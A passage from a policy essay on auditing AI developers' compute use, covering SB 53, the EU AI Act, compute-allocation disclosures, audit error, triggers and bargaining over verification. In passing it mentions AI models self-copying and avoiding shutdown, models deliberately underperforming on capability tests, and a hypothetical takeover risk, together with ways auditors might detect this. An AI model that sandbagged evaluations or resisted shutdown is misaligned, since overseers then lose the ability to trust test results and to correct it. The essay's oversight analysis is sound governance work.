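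Existing law might provide a way to enforce the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. A company that advertised its audits but never held them could face a claim that it had misled customers, though the accord itself does not provide for such a claim.

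Six competitors probably signed more readily because so little depended on the answers to disputed questions. A signer who thinks frontier models are about to become dangerous and one who thinks the danger is exaggerated can both hire an auditor.

### Laws that reach compute

Some binding rules refer to compute. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed exactly a year earlier. SB 1047's requirements would have included annual third-party audits, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. SB 53 doesn't require these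 audits, but it forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

The EU AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation that includes the computing power used to train it, and to give that documentation to the AI Office on request. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. The Commission's power to enforce these duties was due to start on 2 August 2026.

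The US Commerce Department issued the newest rule on 16 November 2026. It requires suppliers to get a license before sending chips to foreign data centers that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. A data center that won't answer questions about its customers counts as a potential violator. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the rule a landmark, if Commerce enforces it.

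| Rule | What it counts | What the authorities can see | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Operations used to train one model | Published frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Operations used to train one model | Training records on request; the Commission can also evaluate the model | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
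| Commerce rule on rented compute | Chips available to Chinese customers abroad | License applications and answers about customers | Export restrictions |

None of these rules requires a developer to disclose what share of its compute goes to research that makes AI more capable. SB 53 and the EU AI Act use the number of operations that went into a particular model, and the Commerce rule concerns who is renting compute. A company could comply with all three while moving most of its chips from serving customers to building the next model.

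Lawmakers use compute because they can measure it. *Beyond the Threshold*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a training run either reached 10²⁶ operations or it didn't, whereas a rule about dangerous capabilities has to rely on contested benchmarks. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, reply that compute is a poor stand-in for danger. They argue that a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one, and that better algorithms can replace compute. Both points seem right, since a measure can be easy to check and still be a poor guide to danger.

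Congress may change the current rules. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require independent audits of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press. A bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would displace state law on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). That would presumably include SB 53.

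### A proposal to audit all of a company's compute

Interest in checking how AI companies use compute grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools that a slowdown would need if one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has since proposed a specific tool. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should regularly report how they divide their compute among uses, and that outside auditors should verify the reports.

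Lifland wants the disclosures as a first step toward deliberately slowing AI development, with or without conditions attached. He argues that almost any limit short of switching chips off requires them, even a limit that doesn't mention compute. For example, if a company promises not to use a new model internally for three months, an auditor who can see only some of its chips can't tell whether the model is running on the others. He rates his confidence in the argument as medium.

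Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the disclosures would work, in four steps.

First, the company logs everything that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip and the period. For a research job, the log also records who owns it, the code and data it used, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text will be used in training. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data. Research jobs can now start other jobs with no human involved, so without a record of which job started which, an auditor would see thousands of separate tasks and couldn't tell which belonged to the same project.

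Second, the company adds up the chip-hours and sorts them by purpose. It first converts them to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, so an hour on a chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as two. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps make AI more capable. That covers experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and any internal use of AI to support these. Safety research that also improves capabilities counts too. The company also estimates idle compute, such as spare machines and new racks that are not yet running.

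Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |

Capabilities work takes 66% in this example if the last row counts toward it. In the example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

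Third, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category really belongs under capabilities, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one misplaced project. If only 2% is misplaced, the chance is 45%, but it rises above 99.9% after six months of fortnightly samples. These figures hold only if readers would recognize a misplaced project from its description and the company describes its projects honestly. The sample also covers only the compute in the log.

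Fourth, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland says the auditor must confirm that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims, and that there is no significant compute it can't see. The second check requires an inventory of the company's chips, including those it rents, as well as a log of their use.

The company would also need something to lose by misreporting. Dean and Larsen suggest first putting the figures in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, where a false statement about compliance can bring a penalty. The figures would later be required in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law with stronger penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully, since none would want to sign a false report. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, the proposal would lose its starting point.

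### How accurate the figures would be

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is good enough to enforce a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to improve how their figures look. Executives might lie, staff might hide work from executives, or a company might drift toward whatever looks better under the categories without anyone intending to deceive. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this is their own judgment about a system that nobody has yet built at full scale.

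Whether 6% is small depends on what it is 6% of. If it is 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 20% of its compute for capabilities work might really be using 26%, nearly a third more. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, the margin would be 60,000 chips. At about 40% of peak speed, those chips could pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about five days and California's threshold in seven weeks. The audit could therefore show convincingly that a company had cut its capabilities work from two-thirds of its compute to about a fifth, but it couldn't by itself rule out one more large training run.

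Honest mistakes in sorting jobs will partly cancel out over many reports. But a company trying to understate its research will skew each report in the same direction, so twenty reports may be no more accurate than one. Negotiators would need to know whether the 6% error is random or deliberate before they based a cap on it.

Better auditing can't remove disagreement over what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define it crisply and that there are many borderline cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as nothing on the permitted side has large benefits for capabilities. That may be true of a disclosure that only informs the public, but if a legal cap depended on the figure, a company near the limit would contest every borderline project. The earnout disputes over "commercially reasonable efforts" suggest how this might go. A developer and a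 regulator would have to agree in advance on how to count, for example, research that makes a model both safer and more useful.

### Checking without reading the records

A compute log contains much of what a developer most wants to keep secret. Other proposals are meant to show what a cluster of chips is doing while revealing less of that information.

Researchers studying how governments could check each other's AI work divide the task much as Lifland does. In 2025 they proposed six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one need not ruin the rest. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The scheme tests only whether a country follows a technical rule. The researchers leave the question of whether the rule addresses the underlying danger for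 other work.

Another method puts recorders at the edge of a cluster to capture the data going in and out. The checker then reruns some of the declared work elsewhere and compares the results. A match is good evidence that the cluster did what its owner declared. But the checker needs the declared model and data in some protected form, and enough computing power to repeat the work.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that needs neither step. It relies on the fact that chips training a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering customers' questions mostly receive and return short pieces of text. The design caps network traffic to each group of chips at a level high enough for answering questions but too low for frontier training. It also sends incoming requests to groups at random. Training a model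 larger than today's biggest on that cluster would then be extremely inefficient, though not impossible.

| Approach | What the checker examines | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's audit | Logs, code, and some transcripts | What share of all compute went to each purpose |
| Recording traffic and rerunning work | Data crossing the cluster's edge, and samples of the declared work | The cluster did the work that its owner declared |
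| Lucid Computing's traffic limits | The network equipment and its settings | The cluster was badly suited to training a frontier model |

The last two approaches suit different bargains than the first does. A limit on traffic could support a promise that a data center only serves customers. It can't show how a research cluster divides its time between safety and capabilities, because both kinds of experiment may need the same fast connections. Dean and Larsen's audit checks that division directly, but it requires letting an outsider read far more.

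Experience with arms control suggests that this conflict won't go away. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban needed on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

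In that case, the parties reached a deal by dropping whatever they couldn't agree how to check. According to the article, verification problems in AI may make each other worse. Better analysis of monitoring data catches more violations, but it also reveals more about each side's legitimate work, which gives both a reason to share less data.

### Who would do the checking

The September accord and the AI Futures Project's proposal both depend on outside auditors. Under the accord, the companies hire them. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a market for such auditors will always favor speed and low cost over safety. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a grade could go to a more lenient agency. The penalties for bad ratings came years later, if at all. Scholl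 also mentions the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who paid a fine of just $745,000.

Scholl criticizes a plan for government-licensed private auditors, but the argument applies at least as well to the accord, which has no licensing. It applies less to a compute audit that publishes its methods, unresolved discrepancies and samples every two weeks, because outsiders could spot some of the mistakes.

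In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside AI companies with ongoing, employee-like access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as the first of three steps toward slowing frontier AI development, and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call for a slowdown the same day. These evaluators could see how a company uses its compute without waiting for a report, but they might come to depend on the company's goodwill, as the rating agencies did.

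The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended in August that CAISI, a public body, lead a new organization for AI verification, which would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. Both sides could measure error rates there before writing them into a contract, and the 6% estimate would benefit from such a test. Leading the organization would also give CAISI a role in checking compute, which its current agreements with developers do not appear to include. Independent researchers have trouble getting the chips for this sort of work. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier described this shortage to Broadband Breakfast's panel as a move toward "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to computing power can hold the laboratories to account.

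Developers can't easily settle these terms among themselves. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that an agreement among competing laboratories to slow down could illegally restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. An existing statute that shields joint research offers only partial protection. The firm therefore considers government involvement important, along with a possible new exemption from Congress. A public body may have to be involved in a shared cap on capabilities research even if every company would sign without one.

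## Which verification terms need a shared forecast

The people who would negotiate over a developer's compute disagree about what its records will show and, more broadly, about the future of AI. Some expect AI to endanger humanity within a few years, and others expect it to spread about as gradually as electricity did. If they had to settle these disagreements first, they might never reach a verification deal, so it matters which of its terms depend on a shared forecast.

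### How far apart the forecasts are

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to bring two such groups closer together. It recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought the risk was high. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the concerned participants were specialists. According to Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the two sides read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the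 attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues trace it to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Aumann's theorem implies that people with a common prior who believed each other's announcements should have reached the same estimate. Their continued disagreement is therefore decent evidence of different priors, though some participants may have doubted each other's reasoning instead.

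The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two sides agree about which way this evidence would point, but most of the questions that mattered to one group mattered much less to the other.

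Specialists also disagree with each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's survey of April and May 2026 asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expected it by 2050 if it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Experts and superforecasters had moved closer together on AI's likely impact since the previous summer, while the gap between experts and the public had widened slightly.

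A developer and an outside body may disagree more than two groups of experts do. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and Morning Consult polled 10,980 US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The public figure was 44% in September. The staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%.

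The two groups nearly agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about how fast it would improve. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each thought current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Anthropic sells AI, so its staff have reasons for hope unrelated to evidence, and people who took a job there were probably more hopeful to begin with. Still, a dispute that is mostly about the future helps negotiators, because a contract can refer to tests that both sides will see later.

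People with opposed forecasts have already agreed on some policies. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by the *AI 2027* team, which thinks AI could transform the world within a decade, and the *AI as Normal Technology* team, which expects gradual change. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. The other team expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

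Both groups nonetheless want independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems regularly, developers to disclose their safety measures, and governments to watch for secret bursts of AI progress inside companies. Two members of the first group, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, later worked on the proposal for compute disclosures. The joint list doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI. The groups agreed on measures that require little sacrifice whichever group is right, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they would agree on measures that require a large sacrifice if one side is wrong.

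Large stakes can also make differences in forecasts unimportant. One skeptic in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. In the running example, an inspection that costs the regulator 10 and brings 200 if it finds a breach is worth making at a forecast above 5%, before counting any concession. If finding a breach were worth 10,000, a forecast above 0.1% would be enough. An official could hold either group's view, 0.12% or 20%, and still want the inspection.

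### Limits that depend on what AI can do

Lifland distinguishes unconditional limits on AI development from conditional ones. An unconditional limit might hold compute for AI research to 10% of a company's total throughout the period of fastest progress, while a conditional limit applies only if a risk assessment or capability test gives a certain result. "Quasi-conditional" limits fall in between, because someone adjusts them as events unfold without having fixed the rule beforehand. In a contract, a conditional limit is a contingent term triggered by the result of the assessment or test.

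Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that a developer must have ready once a model acquires it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. His main example is a model that could advise a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to prevent determined users from getting the advice and terrorists from stealing the model. According to Karnofsky, people can adopt the commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent. Those who expect the capability soon will expect to need important safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever arrive will expect to do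 little besides testing. IFP also argues that concrete thresholds might let people with different predictions compromise.

Neither gives numbers for the argument, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer 100 and is worth 200 to the regulator if a model has the dangerous capability and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose also that the regulator offers a concession in return and that the test is always right.

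| Developer's forecast of the capability | Regulator's forecast | Contract zone if the safeguard is required now | Contract zone if it is required only once a model has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | none | 5 to 80 |
| 40% | 40% | none | 40 to 80 |
| 5% | 5% | none | 5 to 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 100 to 120 | 60 to 120 |
| 40% | 5% | none | none |

With an unconditional requirement, the developer's forecast doesn't matter, because the developer pays 100 whatever happens. The regulator must put the chance of the capability at 50% or more. The conditional requirement works whenever the developer's forecast is no more than twice the regulator's, so a shared forecast is enough but not necessary. It also passes the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues. At a concession of 30, for example, both sides gain under any single forecast between 15% and 30%. The parties do have to agree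 that the safeguard would be worth its cost if the capability appeared. Someone who thinks terrorists could never use such advice has no reason to give anything up for the commitment.

One kind of rule adjusts itself without any capability test. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one and the rule is a small burden, but if they improve very fast, the burden is large. The paper argues that skeptics of rapid self-improvement may therefore accept the rule. It has the effect of a contingent term but refers only to dates, so nobody can dispute whether a trigger condition has been met. An auditor would still have to decide which jobs count as AI research.

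Another of its proposals puts a forecast into the contract. The government would require each company to stay below a maximum level of existential risk, for instance 1% a month, as estimated by several outside assessors. By the median skeptic's forecast of 0.12% for the whole period to 2100, no company would come near that limit. The AI Futures Project's illustration instead assumes a 75% chance that AI takes over if development goes ahead at full speed. Parties holding these two forecasts would agree to the same wording but expect it to restrict companies very differently. The proposal combines the assessors' estimates using fixed weights that are the same for every company, so the parties have to accept somebody else's forecast as binding, much as the drug companies in the multiple sclerosis scheme accepted a model they didn't believe for calculating payments. The AI Futures Project considers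 this the best approach if done well, but admits that companies would press the assessors to find their AI safe and that a hostile government could abuse a rule that rests on judgment.

### What each clause needs

Six clauses would appear in almost any agreement to verify compute. The table sorts them by what the parties must share. This sorting is inferred from the theorems and the real contracts, and does not appear in Lifland or in Dean and Larsen.

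| Clause | What the parties must share | What they can go on disputing |
|---|---|---|
| What the company logs | A definition | Anything about AI's future |
| How it classifies work | A definition, if the rule avoids predicting what research will lead to | Whether a project is dangerous |
| How much error the audit may have | A view of how often the audit would catch a false figure | Whether the figures are false |
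| What triggers a duty | A test, and a view of what its results mean | Whether and when the trigger will fire |
| What follows a breach | Roughly, the odds that a violator gets caught | How likely a breach is |
| When the terms expire or come up for review | Dates, and the kind of evidence that would change the terms | How soon that evidence will arrive |

Logging comes closest to needing no forecast. Two people who disagree completely about AI risk can count the same chip-hours, but they need to agree on the units. Suppose a company uses 100,000 new chips for capabilities work and 300,000 old ones to serve customers. If the contract counts a new chip as two old ones, capabilities work takes 40% of the compute, and if it counts one as three, the share is 50%. That choice doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, but the parties have to make it before they know which figure helps them.

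Classification is harder because Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities work. Classifying a project to understand a model's reasoning therefore requires a forecast of whether it will also make the next model better. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests that a company use 70% of its compute to serve customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capabilities, and it assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would. If the true spillover were equivalent to 15%, capabilities work would in effect get 20% of the compute instead of 10%.

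It also proposes a rule that doesn't need the forecast. The company would have to publish the code and results of everything it ran on its safety compute, apart from approved exceptions. If it used this compute to improve its models, it would be sharing the improvements with all its competitors. The auditor would only have to check that the company had published the work. The minimum could start at 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if the whole amount went to capabilities. But researchers may avoid using their most advanced methods in safety work if they have to publish the code.

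The allowed error can be a fixed number. If the parties want capabilities work to stay below 20% of compute and an audit may be wrong by 6 percentage points, they can set the reported limit at 14%. But the number is useful only if both sides trust it, so concordant beliefs matter here. Suppose an audit that never raises a false alarm reports no breach. If everyone thinks the audit catches 80% of breaches, the regulator's forecast of a breach falls from 40% to 12% and the developer's falls from 5% to 1%. If the regulator thinks the audit catches half, its forecast falls only to 25%.

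The parties can sign without agreeing on the auditor's catch rate, but then a clean report may do little to resolve any disagreement about compliance. They can measure the rate without discussing AI risk. For example, a company could plant mislabeled jobs in a test log and count how many the auditor finds.

Triggers have caused the most trouble in practice. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was an if-then commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which replaced that approach in February 2026, calls the pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The company's models had come close to some thresholds, and it often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed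 most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case that the rest of the industry should act.

The company had also hoped that the thresholds would create more consensus about AI risk, but it reports that this mostly didn't happen. This matters for the claim that parties can skip the shared forecast, because although they didn't need to agree on when a model would become dangerous, they did need a test whose results everyone would interpret the same way.

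Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the duty begins when easier tests indicate that the capability is near. A buffer makes the conditional limit in the example more like an unconditional one. If half of the harmless models also trigger the duty, the developer needs a concession of at least 52.5 instead of 5, still less than the 80 the regulator would give. If four in five do, the developer needs at least 81, so there is no deal. A test that nearly every new model fails therefore requires the parties to agree on much more than a test that few harmless models fail.

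Critics also worry that triggers come too late. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would have countries stop when they find certain capabilities, and one reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. The AI Futures Project has a similar concern about waiting until AI can replace all human software engineers, because AI may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that this has happened. Its members' median forecasts for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strong limits today would be clearly good. But they all support starting a moderate version now as a pilot, because institutions need the practice. Starting early is one answer to the problem of late triggers, though it brings back some of the burden that the trigger was meant to avoid.

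The developer may also influence the trigger. Once a model has the capability, declaring it costs the developer 100 in the example. If the penalty for hiding it is 200, a developer that cares only about money will declare the capability only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 50%. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might train models to underperform on tests of AI research, and thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on such tasks and having AI systems search the company's research records. OpenAI's clause with Microsoft created the opposite incentive, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that the trigger had fired. In both cases, the remedy is to have someone other than the developer run the test.

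Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one original goal was to make developers hurry to build safeguards because it would be embarrassing to fall short. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. This counts heavily against promises that a company can make and withdraw alone, but less against a contract with a regulator, who gives something in return and can hold the developer to it. Karnofsky's 2024 article had already allowed for the problem with escape clauses, which let a company stop complying if a rival outside the agreement is about to overtake it.

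A penalty clause deters a developer only if the developer itself thinks it is likely enough to be caught. Suppose a breach would bring the developer 30 and the penalty is 100. The developer will comply if it puts the chance of getting caught above 30%. If the regulator thinks the chance is 80% and the developer thinks it is 20%, both may sign, and the developer will then break the rule. The forecasts don't have to match, but both must be above 30%. Publishing the results of the auditor's trial runs would help, as would larger penalties. The AI Futures Project thinks that, with harsh enough penalties, whistleblower interviews might be sufficient to verify how a company uses its compute.

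Expiry and review terms need dates more than forecasts, partly because forecasts change quickly. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another *AI 2027* writer, moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A contract based on their 2025 forecasts would have been out of date within months.

Measures also go out of date. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute when it answers to perform equally well. The gains from extra compute at the answering stage level off for each model, so thresholds based on training compute are still informative, but the level of capability they correspond to may change. Lifland warns that if limits only delay training runs, researchers would keep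 inventing better algorithms in the meantime, and capabilities could jump suddenly when the limits end.

A deal can also lapse because it has gone well. Suppose several clean inspections lower the regulator's forecast of a breach in the coming year from 40% to 10%, while the developer's forecast stays at 5%. The regulator would pay at most 10 for another inspection and the developer would want 15, so they would not renew. The regulator may be making a mistake, since its forecast is low partly because the inspections exist. An agreement that continues unless both sides end it would avoid the problem.

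### A developer that already knows the answer

All of these terms are harder to negotiate when the developer knows whether it has broken the rule. As before, a guilty developer needs a concession of 110, but access is worth only 70 to the regulator on average. So only clean developers, which need 10, would sign, and the audit would find no violations. Karnofsky similarly worries that responsible companies will keep voluntary commitments while irresponsible ones rush ahead. The ways to rescue the deal follow from the example's arithmetic, not from any study of real audits.

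One possibility is that somebody values a clean result. Suppose the regulator gains 30 whenever it can show the public that a developer's records are clean. Inspecting costs it 10, so it would concede up to 20 to a clean developer, which needs only 10. The audits still find nothing, but without them guilty developers would sign too. The regulator doesn't have to inspect everyone. At a concession of 15, a guilty developer stays out if it expects an inspection at least one time in seven, assuming that a developer bears costs only when inspected.

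Refusing to sign is also evidence of guilt. If every clean developer signs, anyone who refuses is guilty. If a quarter of clean developers refuse because their trade secrets are too valuable, the chance that a refuser is guilty is about 73%, given the regulator's starting forecast of 40%. Methods that check compute without exposing secrets would make refusals stronger evidence of guilt and inspections cheaper. Assurance matters most when several developers slow down together, because each wants proof that the others are slowing down too. The AI Futures Project suggests that, once all companies trust the risk assessments, they could gradually step back from a race, each responding to the others.

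Deterrence can also make the deal possible if the developer signs before deciding whether to break the rule. Suppose the regulator believes there is a 40% chance of a breach without inspections and would gain 200 from preventing one. A developer willing to break the rule would gain 30 from doing so, but under an agreement the penalty of 100 makes a breach unprofitable. Such a developer needs 40 to sign, to cover the 10 that inspection costs and the 30 it gives up. The regulator will concede up to 70, so any concession from 40 to 70 brings in both kinds of developer. The audits again find nothing, because the companies that signed have obeyed the rule. The same company that would demand 110 to open last year's records might accept 40 to have next year's inspected, so terms about future compute should be easier to negotiate than terms about past compute.

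The remaining remedy is compulsion. Suppose the regulator can ask a court for the records without offering anything, and the case costs each side 2. If both sides put the court's chance of agreeing at 95%, a guilty developer will sign for 3.5, since it will probably have to open its records anyway, and the regulator will concede up to 5.5. At 80%, the guilty developer wants 20 and the regulator will concede only 16. The two figures are equal at 90%, and below that the two sides can't reach a deal. A clean developer would sign for nothing to avoid the legal costs. Weak powers of compulsion are therefore not enough to get guilty developers to sign, and a guilty developer that underestimates the court's chance of agreeing will refuse even when the powers are strong. The AI Futures Project notes that a US agency able to compel audits might need an act of Congress.

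### Waiting for a better law

Congress is considering AI bills that could make a private agreement unnecessary or much better for one side. If the law will give one side all the gains from a deal, the vote resembles the deadline in Yildiz's bargaining model. The closer the deadline, the less optimism it takes to delay a deal. Suppose each side puts the chance of a favorable law at 60%. These chances add up to 120%, so their optimism is 20 points. If delay costs 2% of the deal's value each month, then by his formula they will wait for a vote six months away, because that takes only 13 points. Waiting for a vote two years away would take 62 points, so they would sign now.

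Both sides may be too optimistic about the law they are waiting for. IFP warns that if automated AI research starts to cause serious harm, public pressure could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centers, so a developer that holds out for a lenient law might get one of those instead. The government might also change its mind while a regulator holds out for a strict law, a risk the AI Futures Project warns about with delay in general.

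The prospect of new evidence is a weaker reason to delay. In Yildiz's model, optimists wait because they expect events to persuade the other side soon. Few participants in the 2023 study could have expected this for their disagreement about the overall risk, because resolving one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap by 2030. If neither side expects to persuade the other soon, they have little reason to put off signing. A pending compute audit is a better reason to wait, because its result could change minds within weeks.

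The parties can also make the deal depend on whether a law passes. In the original example, the developer forecasts a 5% chance of a breach and the regulator forecasts 40%. Suppose a proposed law would give the regulator access without any concession, and the regulator puts the chance that it passes at 80% while the developer puts it at 5%. The regulator expects to gain 56 by waiting, so it will concede at most 14 for access now. The developer expects to lose 0.75 by waiting, so it needs at least 14.25. No fixed concession is acceptable to both.

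Now suppose they agree on access immediately, with a concession that the developer must return if the law passes. If it passes, each side ends up where it would have been had they waited. The bargain therefore depends only on the case where the law doesn't pass, and there the contract zone is the original one, from 15 to 70. They no longer have to discuss the chance that Congress acts. But having to return 42.5 if the law passes gives the developer another reason to lobby against it.
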